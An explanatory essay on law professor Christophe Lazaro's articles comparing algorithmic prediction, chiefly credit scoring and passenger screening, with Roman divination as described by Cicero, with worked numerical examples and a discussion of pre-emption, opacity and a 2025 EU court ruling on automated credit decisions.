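# Christophe Lazaro on predictive algorithms and the pre-emption of the future

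## What has Christophe Lazaro written about algorithmic prediction?

Christophe Lazaro is a professor of law and society at UCLouvain, a French-speaking university in Belgium. Between 2018 and 2023 he published three articles, one of them with a co-author, on predictive analytics, which uses statistical and machine-learning methods to estimate unknown facts or future events from past and present data. Banks use these methods to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and police forces use them to estimate the risk of an offence. Insurers, retailers and hospitals also use them.

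Lazaro argues that such methods do more than describe the future. A bank that calculates a borrower's risk of default makes one possible future present as a number on a screen. The bank then treats the number as a reason to act, and if it refuses the loan, for example, it can close off something the borrower might otherwise have done. Lazaro finds a similar pattern in Roman divination, the reading of signs in entrails, lightning and the flight of birds. Many journalists and consultants call algorithms oracles, and in *Algorithmic Divination*, Lazaro (2023) treats this as more than a figure of speech, as a serious proposition about how people know the world and act in it.

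Lazaro came to the subject from law, having also studied philosophy and anthropology. His earlier research dealt with the legal and philosophical questions that prostheses raise, and led to a doctoral thesis in Florence and the prize-winning book *La prothèse et le droit*. He is listed as a member of CNPEN, France's national pilot committee on digital ethics, as is the computer scientist Laurence Devillers. In February 2021, Devillers and Serge Abiteboul, of the French research institute Inria, interviewed Lazaro for a computing blog hosted by *Le Monde*.

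In that interview, Binaire's *Magie numérique et défis juridiques* (2021), Lazaro spoke of an obsession with the predictive virtues of artificial intelligence. He called the expression "real-time prediction" crazy, since a prediction concerns the future. He wanted to understand how people get from the output of an AI system to knowledge about the future that hardly anyone feels able to dispute. He conceded that algorithmic prediction is understandable when it rests on experimental validation and comes with confidence rates, but said that some algorithmic predictions are in certain respects closer to magic than to science. He gave no example of either kind, which is a pity because the concession narrows his thesis a good deal and he never makes the distinction so plainly in the articles.

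### From past loans to a refusal

In an invented example that illustrates the argument, a bank has records of 10,000 past loans, 800 of which ended in default. Each record includes details about the borrower, such as income, employment and housing, and whether the loan was repaid. These records are the training data. Learning from them is called supervised learning because every record includes the outcome to be predicted.

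Logistic regression, a common method, gives each characteristic a weight, adds up the weighted values to get a sum *z*, and turns *z* into a probability with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the known outcomes as closely as possible. A new applicant whose sum is −2 gets a score of about 0.12, which is the applicant's estimated probability of default.

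The bank can test the model on old loans that it left out of the training data. If about 12 in every 100 borrowers with this score defaulted, the score is accurate, at least for people like those in the records. This is roughly the validation that Lazaro had in mind in the interview.

The bank also needs a threshold to turn a score of 0.12 into a decision. Suppose it earns €1,000 when a borrower repays and loses €9,000 when a borrower defaults. Lending breaks even at a default probability of 0.10, because 0.9 × 1,000 equals 0.1 × 9,000. At 0.12 the bank expects to lose €200 on the loan, so it refuses. If it recovered more of its money and lost only €5,000 on a default, the threshold would rise to about 0.17, and the same applicant would get the loan. The decision therefore depends on costs and policies that are not in the applicant's data. Of 100 people whom the bank refuses at 0.12, about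 88 would have repaid, but the bank will not find out which ones because it never lent to them.

None of this requires the bank to know why people default. Lazaro lists some of the "alternative data" that lenders can correlate with credit history: browsing patterns, typos in text messages, the time an applicant takes to fill out a form, and phone battery level. A low battery may be correlated with default without causing it, perhaps because both are linked to irregular working hours. The correlation is enough for prediction as long as it lasts. But the bank can't use it to reduce defaults, because charging a phone doesn't make anyone a safer borrower. Once applicants hear of the rule and charge their phones, the correlation will weaken. A bank that wants fewer defaults has to look for causes, such as a repayment date that falls just before payday.

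Without the column that records how each loan ended, an algorithm can still sort the borrowers into groups with similar characteristics, which is called unsupervised learning. It might group people who apply for small sums after midnight, though nobody told it to look for them. Such categories can be baffling. *Le pouvoir « divinatoire » des algorithmes* (2018), the first of Lazaro's three articles, borrows an example from a French report on research ethics, in which a useful category for a library's recommendation system is readers who ask for a loan between 3 and 3.15 in the afternoon. Grouping borrowers doesn't give their probability of default, which can only be estimated with the repayment records.

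### The three articles

The 2018 article appeared in *Anthropologie et Sociétés*, a journal of Université Laval in Quebec, in an issue on divining and foreseeing. In it, Lazaro reads Cicero's treatise on divination alongside the claims of big-data enthusiasts. He ends by warning that predictive systems may reduce people to a profile and leave them no chance to give their own account of their lives.

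Four years later, Lazaro moved from divination to government in an article written with Marco Rizzi of the UWA Law School in Australia. In *Predictive analytics and governance*, Lazaro and Rizzi (2022) use documents from European institutions to sketch a "sociotechnical imaginary", the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's term for a shared, institutionally supported vision of a desirable future reached through science and technology. They treat pre-emption, which means acting before any definite threat has formed, as one use of prediction among several, whereas Lazaro's 2018 article treated it as the general tendency of predictive systems. Lazaro and Rizzi call their article the first step of a broader project on "AI, Law and the Future". No sequel by either author from 2024 to 2026 has come to light, nor has much discussion of the three articles by other scholars.

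The 2023 article, in *Information & Culture*, is an English reworking of the French one, with the same subtitle, the same structure and most of the same quotations from Cicero. In it, Lazaro cites his article with Rizzi but not the French original, so a reader who knows only the English text could easily date the argument five years too late. The French and English articles are better counted as two versions of one argument than as separate support for it.

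The new material is mostly about credit and draws in part on a blog post co-written by Lazaro's colleague Diana Mocanu. Lazaro writes that most of the characteristics lenders use can lead to unfair discrimination, directly or indirectly. If the training data reflect past inequality, the model will give a lower score to any applicant who shares features with a group that lenders served badly before. In the example above, suppose the bank had for years lent to one district only on harsh terms, and more borrowers there had defaulted as a result. The model would learn that the district is risky because the records do show more defaults there.

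Lazaro also came to describe his opponents' case more cautiously. In 2018 he wrote about algorithms whose promoters present them as infallible. In the corresponding passage from 2023, he describes a verdict "less prone to error than its human counterparts", and he cites a finding by Robert Bartlett and colleagues that AI systems in lending discriminate about 40 percent less than human loan officers. Lazaro does not consider this a full answer, because a better record makes a system look objective, which makes its remaining failings harder to uncover. Corporations and states also apply these systems at a scale no diviner ever reached.

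The other addition is explainability. According to Lazaro, diviners had to interpret an ambiguous sign, whereas people now expect an algorithm's makers to explain how it reached its result. The bank can easily explain the small model above by listing its weights, but even specialists may be unable to explain the result of a large neural network.

Lazaro makes a technical mistake in one of the new passages. He says that engineers have developed safeguards against spurious correlations, and his first example is cost-sensitive classification, a method that allows for some errors costing more than others, as in the calculation with €9,000 and €5,000. This method moves the threshold for accepting borrowers, but it doesn't show whether battery level has any lasting connection with default. Testing the model on new borrowers from a different year or region would be a safeguard of the kind he means.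 He is still right that a modern lender works under more checks than a reader of entrails did, and he accepts that these checks justify "stronger truth claims".

### Which kind of learning does he mean?

A larger difficulty is that Lazaro is inconsistent about whether he means supervised or unsupervised learning. In a note to the French article, he says that he mainly has in view unsupervised methods, in which an algorithm finds structure in the data by itself, and he repeats this in the main text of the English version. Yet the applications he goes on to discuss include credit scores and predictions of reoffending, which are normally supervised, because the lender knows which loans failed and the authorities know who was arrested again. Five pages later in the English version, he describes the methods as "chiefly, supervised learning and reinforcement learning" (the latter is learning by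 trial and error from rewards), and he doesn't try to reconcile this with his earlier statement.

Lazaro may not have meant the earlier passages to cover every predictive system. They are about discovering unexpected patterns, where unsupervised methods do matter. He also told Binaire that he is a bit "handicapped" with machines, and that understanding so little about them drives him to question specialists.

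Still, the slip weakens his argument, because his picture of a machine finding regularities that nobody asked it to look for fits a credit score badly. People at the bank decided to predict default, defined it, perhaps as a payment ninety days late, and chose which years of lending to learn from. Supervised learning also supplies known outcomes against which to measure errors, so it is the kind of prediction that can most readily meet the standard Lazaro set in the interview.

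The rest of Lazaro's argument does not depend on unsupervised learning. Supervised models also rely on correlation, can be as opaque, and carry past inequality forward through the outcomes they learn from. Their scores still give officials and loan officers grounds to act. The correction even supports Lazaro in one respect, because choosing what to predict is a human judgement that users no longer see once they have the score. For instance, a reoffending model trained on arrests predicts arrests, which depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

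### Treating diviners and algorithms alike

In the 2018 and 2023 articles, Lazaro asks of both divination and algorithms what they claim to know about the future, on what grounds, and what the world would have to be like for such knowledge to be possible. Cicero's defender of divination has to assume that gods, fate and nature are connected closely enough for a mark on a liver to be a sign of a future event. Credit scoring can yield such knowledge only if the traces people leave in databases can stand in for the people themselves.

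Anthropologists call this approach symmetry, and Lazaro takes it from Bruno Latour and Eduardo Viveiros de Castro. It is meant to keep scholars from dismissing other people's practices as irrational or valuing them only so far as they resemble science. It also keeps Lazaro from condemning algorithms at the outset. He complains that critics have attacked only the most radical uses of data analysis and its fantasies of objectivity, and he would rather see research on how the new methods combine with older scientific ones.

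Lazaro limits the comparison to Greece and Rome, and above all to Cicero's treatise of 44 BC, because divination varies so much across the world that a general account would lose all detail. He concentrates on what Cicero calls artificial divination, in which a trained person observes and interprets signs, and gives much less attention to dreams and inspired speech. The choice is sensible, but artificial divination is the form that most resembles data analysis, so some of the likeness he finds comes from the selection.

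Another drawback of symmetry is that it leaves out whether the predictions come true. One could fully describe the knowledge a credit model is supposed to provide and the sort of world it assumes without knowing whether 12 in 100 borrowers with that score default. Lazaro could fairly reply that he wants to explain why people accept a verdict, and that accuracy is only part of the explanation, since an applicant whom the bank turns down never sees the test results. That seems right, provided nobody takes the comparison as evidence that algorithms predict no better than reading entrails does.

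His evidence also comes from a narrower range of sources than the method seems to call for. In the interview with Binaire, he urged researchers to stop discussing the ethics of AI in the abstract and to study particular practices in context. His articles, however, draw on treatises, scholarship and policy papers. They include no fieldwork in a bank or a police station, and so no observation of how a loan officer responds to a figure such as 0.12.

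## What do predictive algorithms share with Roman divination?

Most of Lazaro's ancient evidence comes from Falconer's 1923 translation of *On Divination*, where Cicero defines divination as "the foresight and knowledge of future events". The treatise is an imaginary debate between Cicero and his brother Quintus, as Harland notes in *Assyrians, Chaldeans, Egyptians, Celts, and others*. Quintus defends divination in the first book and Cicero attacks it in the second. Cicero casts himself as the sceptic, which is surprising because he was an augur, one of the officials who read signs for the Roman state. Lazaro follows scholars who think Cicero wanted to fight superstition without damaging religion.

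### Results before causes

Quintus asks his brother to judge divination by its results. He says the philosophers Carneades and Panaetius should stop asking whether Jupiter ordered the crow to croak on the left and the raven on the right, since people have watched such signs for ages and recorded what followed. Lazaro finds two arguments here. One is *observatio*, the long observation of signs, which Romans passed on by memory and in writing. The other is *eventa*, the outcomes that matched the predictions. A diviner could look up an unfamiliar sign in the Etruscan or augural books, and had to interpret it by conjecture only if nobody had recorded it before.

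Quintus also thinks nobody disputes that frogs signal rain and that certain plants heal, though he can't explain either. He claims that observation shows what will follow "in most instances", not always. A bank makes a similar claim about borrowers with a score of 0.12, but its claim is numerical.

Marcus has two objections. The first is about evidence. He says his brother's stories may be true by accident or invented, and he asks how long anyone observed entrails and how the soothsayers agreed on which cleft in a liver meant danger. The second is about causes. Marcus asks what could connect a cleft in a liver with a small addition to his purse. Physicians also predict the course of an illness from pulse and breath, and pilots expect a storm when they see dolphins making for harbour, but Marcus says that reason can trace those signs to natural causes.

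Lazaro focuses mostly on the objection about causes. The objection about evidence seems to me more useful for judging algorithms, because someone could answer it without knowing any causes. A Roman pilot probably had no idea why dolphins head for harbour. To find out whether dolphins reliably signalled a storm, the pilot needed a count of the days when they came in and no storm followed.

Lazaro compares Quintus with two modern authors. Chris Anderson, a former editor of *Wired*, wrote in "The End of Theory" (2008) that "correlation supersedes causation" and that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves". Eric Siegel wrote in a 2013 book on predictive analytics that we usually don't know about causation and often don't care, because "prediction trumps explanation". Lazaro thinks Quintus says the same thing almost word for word. In 2023 he is harsher about claims like Anderson's,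 calling them greatly exaggerated and attributing them partly to people who stand to profit from AI.

Siegel and Anderson make different claims, though. Siegel describes a practical attitude that suits a firm choosing a model, whereas Anderson says that science can advance without coherent theories. Siegel could be right and Anderson wrong, because a correlation can be enough to predict defaults even if it doesn't help prevent them.

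Quintus is closer to Siegel, but unlike both, he has a theory. He takes it from the Stoics, who held that everything that happens is part of one chain of causes, and he calls signs the tokens of those causes. Lazaro's conclusion that divination rests on a "noncausal succession" of sign and event doesn't fit this passage well, because Quintus thinks the liver and the treasure are connected by causes that people can't see, much as a low phone battery and a missed payment may share a hidden cause.

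### Counting the failures

In Cicero's text, Quintus admits that diviners sometimes err, but he also argues that a single event foretold clearly enough to rule out chance is enough to prove that divination exists. A statistician would reject this argument at once, because people choose the impressive case afterwards. Suppose diviners make 1,000 predictions, each with a 1 in 100 chance of coming true by luck. About ten will come true, and the odds against none coming true are more than 20,000 to 1. Anyone who hears about the ten and not the other 990 will be impressed.

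Quintus says that people checked and recorded results, but he offers only a string of successes. A bank that tests its model on held-out loans avoids this selectivity, because it settles on the model first and then counts every loan, including those the model got wrong. This difference is the best reason for Lazaro's concession that algorithms can make stronger truth claims than diviners could. Lazaro gives the concession one sentence and never describes such a test in the article.

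Lazaro discusses why divination seemed to work, using a 2021 article by Ze Hong and Joseph Henrich on how practices for finding things out evolve. They treat divination as a technology for getting accurate information, and note that diviners often repeat a procedure to make sure the answer isn't due to chance. By Lazaro's account, they trace the overestimation of divination to strong prior belief, underreported failures, and mistakes in inferring other people's beliefs from their actions. For instance, a villager may see neighbours visit a diviner and conclude that they trust the diviner, when they only went as a precaution.

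Lazaro says that the same three errors can inflate confidence in algorithms. Underreporting is the most convincing of them, because a lender never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid, so even an honest test leaves out any mistakes it made in refusing them. In both divination and algorithmic prediction, repeating the procedure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. A credit model that gives 0.12 both times it is run on the same application is consistent, but it could still be wrong.

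### A hidden world to read

Quintus uses three Stoic doctrines to explain why there are signs to read. The gods exist and look after human beings, nothing happens without a cause, and nature is a single whole whose parts respond to one another, which the Greeks called sympathy. He compares time to the unwinding of a cable that brings out nothing new. In his view, only a god knows the whole of it, so people, including diviners, have to rely on signs. Marcus is willing to suppose that nature is one harmonious whole, but he doesn't see why a liver should contain signs about his money.

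Lazaro notices how often enthusiasts for predictive algorithms talk about mining data for hidden insights, and he connects this with the ancient idea that nature has secrets. The data they mine form a copy of life, made of the traces people leave when they use computers and phones. He borrows a remark by Tobie Nathan about Wolof sorcerers in West Africa, that divination serves to establish a place for the invisible more than to uncover hidden things. The sorcerer's invisible place is the *surnature* where spirits live, while the data analyst's is what the French article calls an *infra-nature numérique*, a digital nature underneath the visible one. The English version translates this as "digital infrastructure", which loses the wordplay and suggests ordinary computer equipment.

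The two versions also differ on how the reality diviners seek relates to the reality scientists discover. In 2018, Lazaro wrote that the two of course have nothing to do with each other. The diviner's reality is absolute and eternal, while the scientist's extends only as far as measurement does. In 2023, he wrote only that they are "seemingly not the same", and he doesn't explain why he became less sure.

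The comparison best fits people who believe that the digital copy is complete and objective. A credit model needs only some of the details in a borrower's file to vary with repayment. For several of these details, Marcus's question has an ordinary answer. Income, for example, matters because people repay loans out of it. Typos in text messages are harder to explain. A general comparison with divination overlooks this difference, since a lender's file can contain some signs like the physician's pulse and others more like the liver.

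Lazaro worries that synthetic data would further weaken the link between signs and events. Synthetic data are artificial records that developers can use for training without exposing anyone's personal details. The worry is a fair one about training, and a lender could check it by testing the finished model on real loans.

### Three kinds of opacity

Lazaro finds it paradoxical that people who claim to reveal hidden things with algorithms often can't show how they do it. Drawing on an article by Jenna Burrell, he distinguishes three kinds of opacity.

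Some systems are opaque only to people without the training to understand them. Diviners also had to learn what signs meant and gain experience reading them, and communities ranked diviners by perceived skill. This is the closest of the three parallels. It is also the least troubling, because an independent expert can examine a simple credit model and tell the applicant what is in it.

Other systems are opaque even to specialists. Burrell says that a computer builds its own way of classifying things "without regard for human comprehension". Reigeluth (2018) says in *La prédiction algorithmique comme activité sociale* that engineers and statisticians increasingly treat learning algorithms as black boxes, even when they helped to program them. Lazaro compares this to an ambiguous omen, which a diviner could overlook, take for certain or confuse with its opposite. Cicero similarly compares conjecture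 to a trial, in which prosecutor and defence draw plausible but different conclusions from the same facts.

The parallel is looser here than Lazaro suggests. An omen's meaning is unclear, whereas a score of 0.12 is clear and only the way it was calculated is obscure. I expect this makes errors harder to catch, because people are more likely to seek a second opinion when an answer is vague. Lazaro mentions people whom a system flags as terrorists even though they have no intention of committing terrorism.

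The remaining kind is deliberate secrecy. Companies use intellectual property law and other means to keep outsiders away from their code, and Frank Pasquale has called the result a "black box society". Lazaro names no Roman counterpart. The nearest may be the state's control of official divination, although deciding who may read the signs is different from hiding how they read them. A lecture in the Gifford Archives describes the divination prominent in Roman history as authorised by the state and systematised by its authorities.

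The three kinds of opacity need different remedies. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a trained model, addresses the kind that even specialists can't see through. It can't make a company disclose its files, and an applicant may not understand its findings.

### Why a verdict is hard to doubt

Lazaro takes the word "indubitability" from Martin Holbraad, an anthropologist who studied divination in Cuba, and he wants researchers to ask how a prediction comes to seem beyond question. In Greece and Rome, this was partly because the rules for observing and interpreting signs were so elaborate that hardly anyone could challenge a verdict. If a prophecy failed, people blamed the interpreter rather than the god. The makers of an algorithm can similarly blame bad data or careless users, though a bank that keeps accepting this excuse will lose money if its losses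 continue to exceed the predictions.

People also use predictions to justify their decisions. Lazaro and Rizzi wrote that data now serve, as omens once did, "to immunize decision-making against failure". A loan officer who lends to someone with a score of 0.05 and loses the money can say that the score was good. An officer who refuses the loan is even better protected, because nobody can show that the applicant would have repaid. This account of incentives seems right to me, though Lazaro has no observed case of it.

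*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a woman named only as CK. A mobile phone operator had refused her a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the company had assessed her, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it later claimed that trade secrecy allowed it to say no more. According to the Viennese court that referred the case, the information she received even showed that her credit standing was very good.

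An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had broken data protection law, but the city authorities refused to enforce the decision because they thought the company had told CK enough. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people subject to an automated decision have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible.

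The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling people how much the result would have changed with different data. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the interests on both sides. The scoring company can't always leave responsibility to its client. The same court ruled in 2023, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, that a score itself counts as an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

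The bank could easily produce an explanation of this sort for the applicant it refused at 0.12. Suppose every extra €100 of monthly income lowers the sum *z* by 0.05. With €400 more, *z* would fall from −2 to −2.2 and the score to just under the bank's threshold of 0.10, so the applicant would have got the loan. The bank could tell the applicant this without publishing its weights. It could even work this out for a network that nobody can interpret, by changing the income and running the network again.

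Lazaro, following the French translator José Kany-Turpin, says Marcus found two explanations missing from his brother's defence of divination: why a phenomenon counts as a favourable or unfavourable sign, and how the sign relates to the event. The ruling entitles people like CK to the first kind of explanation, of why their data counted against them, but does not oblige the company to show how those data relate to paying a phone bill.

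### The 40 per cent figure

Lazaro cites the finding that AI systems discriminate 40 percent less than loan officers and presents it as a fact about "creditworthiness assessments". His source is an undated version of a study of American mortgages. The figure appears in a working paper by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019), *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, guarantee many American mortgages against default. They charge lenders a fee set by a grid of 72 cells, based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Two borrowers in the same cell at the same time therefore carry the same price for credit risk. If a lender charges one of them more, the reason must be something other than credit risk. Bartlett and colleagues compared interest rates within cells for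 about 3.6 million thirty-year mortgages from 2009 to 2015.

| Extra interest paid by Latinx and African-American borrowers | All lenders | FinTech lenders |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to buy a home | 7.9 basis points | 5.3 basis points |
| Refinancing | 3.6 basis points | 2.0 basis points |

A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. On the average loan of $234,000, the gap for home buyers is about $185 a year across all lenders and $124 at FinTech lenders, which mainly use algorithms and online platforms. The gap at FinTech lenders is about a third smaller for purchases and 45 per cent smaller for refinancing, hence the rounded figure of 40 per cent.

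The figure measures what lenders add to the price when credit risk is held constant, perhaps because some borrowers shop around less. It compares groups of companies with different customers, so it can't show how a loan officer and an algorithm would treat the same application. Bartlett and colleagues also looked at refusals and found no discrimination by FinTech lenders, but they called those results preliminary because they lacked some of the applicants' individual credit data.

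The result also changed from version to version. An earlier draft by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2018) found that both traditional and FinTech lenders charged minority home buyers an extra 0.08 per cent. The MReport's *Are Algorithms Biased?* described a version in which the gap was almost the same at FinTech lenders (5.3 basis points, or 0.053 per cent) as overall (5.6 basis points). The team's 2022 journal article again found "similar" disparities for both kinds of lender on mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. FinTech lenders did better only on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency.

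That article came out more than a year before Lazaro's, so he was relying on a superseded result. The correction still helps his argument. He wanted to explain why people find algorithmic decisions hard to dispute, and if online lenders were no fairer on these mortgages, their reputation for objectivity is based less on evidence than he thought.

### One omen, many applicants

The largest difference Lazaro admits is the scale on which corporations and states use algorithms. He says the harm divination could do was largely local and fell on individuals, families and small communities. This claim fits Rome poorly, since Roman magistrates took the auspices on behalf of the state, and Lazaro himself mentions both official and private divination.

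Algorithmic predictions reach people differently from Roman ones. Roman officials read a sign for one public decision at a time, while a lender can apply the same weights to every applicant. If the weight given to a district is wrong, it is wrong for everyone who lives there, and an applicant who tries another lender may get the same score.

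## How does prediction turn into pre-emption?

An omen and a credit score both give someone a reason to act before anything has happened. In 2018, Lazaro argued that predictive systems also make it possible to pre-empt behaviour, that is, to shape in advance what a person is able to do. His argument has five steps, most of which he covers briefly in the article's last pages.

### From an uncertain world to a missed flight

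The first step is a view of the world that Lazaro calls "life as pure contingency". He takes the idea from *Preemption, precaution, preparedness* (2010) by Ben Anderson, a geographer at Durham University (not Chris Anderson of *Wired*). Anderson describes governments that, unlike the Stoics, assume the future is not already fixed, because people, goods and money move through networks too complex for the future to follow from the past. Harmful things also grow inside useful ones, so a terrorist looks like any other traveller and a virus spreads on ordinary flights. Once a disaster begins, its effects change as they spread.

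If a threat could be growing anywhere, officials have a reason to collect data on everyone. They use the data to give each person a score, which makes one possible future feel present. Action then seems necessary, and it takes away some of the person's options.

Suppose a traveller pays cash for a one-way ticket the day before a flight, and a screening system gives her a high risk score. The border officer now sees a possible attack linked to a specific passenger, and letting her board looks like choosing to risk it. The officer keeps her off the plane, which prevents whatever she meant to do at her destination.

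The weakest step in the argument is the one from making a future present to acting on it. A score of 0.12 didn't oblige the bank to refuse anyone, because the decision also depended on what a default would cost. Anderson also says that people don't always act on a future that has been made present, and mentions the debate over whether apocalyptic pictures of climate change make them apathetic. Fear of blame probably explains more refusals than how vivid a number is.

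Lazaro explains the steps from prediction to pre-emption using other people's ideas, including the philosopher Brian Massumi's question of how something that has not happened, and may never happen, can move people to act. Massumi studied the Bush administration's doctrine of striking before a threat had fully formed. According to Society and Space's *Ontopower by Brian Massumi*, a review of his book on the subject, no concrete threat exists beforehand to justify the strike, and the strike itself gives the threat a definite form. In *Preemption Today*, Massumi (2025) finds the same logic in China's pre-crime surveillance and in machine-learning systems.

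Lazaro borrows the phrase "societies of clairvoyance" from Frédéric Neyrat to describe societies that try to neutralise the improbable. He takes the term "de-futurisation" from Elena Esposito's work on finance. De-futurising techniques narrow the future while seeming to keep it open, because their users claim to have considered many possible futures. A bank might test its loans against twenty scenarios and then behave as if a twenty-first couldn't occur.

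Ian Kerr and Jessica Earle appear only in the 2022 article that Lazaro wrote with Rizzi. They describe pre-emptive predictions as "intentionally used to diminish a person's range of future options", and their main example is a no-fly list. A no-fly list exists to take an option away, whereas a bank refuses a loan to avoid losing money, and the applicant's lost option is a side effect. The word "intentionally" would therefore exclude most credit scoring from their definition, though credit scoring fits Lazaro's looser sense of pre-emption. Lazaro also writes of making "any event or action impossible", but his examples, such as a refused loan, fall far short of that.

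### A profile in place of a life story

The 2018 article ends with a warning about profiles that leave people no chance to give their own account. In it, Lazaro plays on the word "prediction", which literally means saying something beforehand, and asks whether anyone still says anything if the numbers speak for themselves.

He then borrows a distinction from the anthropologist Tim Ingold that relies on two meanings of the English verb "tell". People tell stories, and they can also tell from small signs that rain is coming. Lazaro wants to protect the first ability because it guarantees everyone a future to invent. Diviners and algorithms both tell things from signs, but this second meaning is unfortunately lost in Lazaro's English version, which translates the verb back from French as "to say".

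Lazaro's worry is close to that of Antoinette Rouvroy of the University of Namur. She calls it "algorithmic governmentality" when people are governed through data profiles and their surroundings instead of being addressed as persons who can understand a rule and decide whether to obey it. Rouvroy (2016), in *Le gouvernement algorithmique ou l’art de ne pas changer le monde*, defines pre-emption as making something that is merely possible either certain or impossible. For example, drivers can break a speed limit and argue with a judge afterwards, but if their cars can't exceed the limit, there is no disobedience to judge or punish.

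*Predicting the Future* (Rona-Tas, 2020) gives a commercial example of the other half of her definition, making things happen. In late 2013, Amazon patented a way of shipping goods that individual customers had not yet ordered.

Rouvroy also discusses credit. Lenders used to look at an applicant's job, finances and family. With big data they can count the bad payers who live in the same kind of district, use the same kind of shop or visit the same online forums as the applicant. Default then begins to look contagious. Rouvroy (2017), in *Penser le sujet comme puissance*, compares the profile to a footprint that comes before the step. She concedes that people could instead use the same algorithms to notice what is unusual about a case and which new possibilities it opens.

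*The disciplinary power of predictive algorithms* (2019) disputes the view that these algorithms reduce people to data and no longer address them as individuals. Credit scoring gives this objection some support, because people who know that lenders score them pay bills early and avoid opening new accounts, much as pupils behave better when a teacher is watching.

A lender can now use a language model to give an applicant written reasons for her score, or even to ask for her side of the story. This answers part of Lazaro's complaint, because it brings words back into the process. Rouvroy's standard is harder to meet, because she considers a decision just if the person who makes it can give reasons for it and stand by them in the case at hand. A model could write fluently about the applicant's income when it was her district that lowered the score. It would be more useful to know whether the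 applicant's reply can change the score, or whether it stays at 0.12 whatever she writes.

### Three ways of acting on the future

In 2022, Lazaro and Rizzi found that analyses too often only criticize algorithmic governmentality and its pre-emptive powers, when governments also use predictions for other purposes. They borrowed three "logics" from Anderson, his term for coherent ways of justifying and guiding present action on the basis of the future. The examples below are also Anderson's.

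| Logic | What people know | What they do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution | They have identified a threat, but its probability is uncertain | Act before the harm is irreversible | Carbon offsets |
| Pre-emption | No definite threat has formed, and they know neither its probability nor its impact | Intervene first, often by narrowing what others can do | The 2003 Iraq war |
| Preparedness | The event may be unavoidable, and they can't calculate its probability | Get ready for the consequences | Rest centres and evacuation points in British cities |

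Lazaro and Rizzi add that law anticipates the future without predicting it. A rule that lets a bank reclaim a loan after three missed payments guides both sides, and nobody has to estimate how likely the borrower is to miss them.

Lazaro and Rizzi's best example shows all three logics in one set of data, passenger name records (PNR). These are the details airlines hold about a booking, such as the itinerary and means of payment. Lazaro and Rizzi discuss three uses from a 2011 European Commission paper. Police can search the records after a crime to untangle a criminal network, which the two authors class as preparedness. Police can also use the data as passengers arrive or leave, to watch or arrest someone who is committing a crime or about to commit one. The authors see both precaution and preparedness in this. In the pre-emptive use, authorities draw on the records to develop criteria for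 assessing passengers before they travel, including people with no criminal record.

The first label, preparedness, is a poor fit for detectives searching bookings after a crime, which is ordinary investigation. Anderson uses the term for keeping services running and people safe after a disaster.

Lazaro and Rizzi notice a puzzle in using predictions for pre-emption. Pre-emption is meant for threats that nobody has identified, but a model learns only from recorded data. They reply mainly that authorities increasingly use predictions this way anyway, by looking for dangerous predispositions in individuals.

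Part of the puzzle comes from the word "unknown". The Commission wanted PNR data to reveal "unknown" suspects, meaning people the police had no previous reason to look at. Such people may still be planning a familiar kind of crime, so a model trained on the bookings of past smugglers may well find another smuggler.

A new kind of attack is much harder to find. Rona-Tas says that machine learning finds patterns in the past, and that the real prediction is the unspoken assumption that those patterns will continue. An algorithm can recognise a Ford Escort, but nobody would expect it to predict what Escorts will look like in ten years. A system could flag bookings that resemble no others, but most odd bookings have innocent explanations. PNR screening is therefore mostly ordinary risk assessment applied to new people. Anderson distinguishes pre-emption from risk calculated from past frequencies,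 which is the kind of risk a credit score measures.

Lazaro did not keep this wider view in 2023. He quoted the article with Rizzi but left out the three logics, and again ended with clairvoyance, pre-emption and the profile. He may have kept the ending of the French text he was reworking. But Anderson, whom he cites in all three articles, warns against assuming that acting on the future always closes it off. In Anderson's account, pre-emption causes new events. The Iraq war, for example, produced new security threats and lucrative markets for private security firms.

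### A good test for a rare threat

Prediction can also fail when the event is rare enough, even if the past is a good guide. Suppose 10 million people travel, 100 of them are plotting an attack, and a test flags 99 per cent of the plotters and clears 99 per cent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 plotters | 99 | 1 |
| 9,999,900 other travellers | 99,999 | 9,899,901 |

Only 99 of the 100,098 flagged travellers are plotters, or about 1 in 1,011. A flagged traveller is still about a hundred times more likely to be a plotter than a traveller chosen at random. That could justify a second look at a passport, but it is a poor reason to keep anyone off a plane.

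The same test would work well on the bank's 10,000 borrowers, of whom 800 defaulted. It would flag 792 of the defaulters and 92 of the others, so about nine in ten flags would be right.

Lazaro cites an article by Timme Bisgaard Munk with "100,000 False Positives for Every Real Terrorist" in its title. He treats false positives as a problem of opacity, as errors that an obscure system can hide. But the false alarms in the table would occur even if everyone could see how the test worked.

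Police who act on a flag usually can't find out whether it was right, just as a bank usually can't find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. If police keep 1,000 flagged travellers from flying and no attack follows, the group may have included one plotter or none.

Sometimes a search turns up a bomb or a written plan, which is evidence in its own right. But the earlier the police step in, the less there is to find, and pre-emption by definition comes before a definite threat. A bank can test its predictions by lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse and seeing who repays, but nobody can run that experiment with suspected bombers. Anderson says that the unintended effects of pre-emption count as neither successes nor failures because, under its logic, doing nothing is never an option.

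### Predictions that produce their own evidence

A prediction can also help cause what it predicts. Rona-Tas warns that local predictions can succeed too well and become self-fulfilling prophecies. Lazaro and Rizzi make a similar point about finance. As Esposito observed, forecasting models before the 2008 crisis did not account for how much the forecasts themselves would affect the market.

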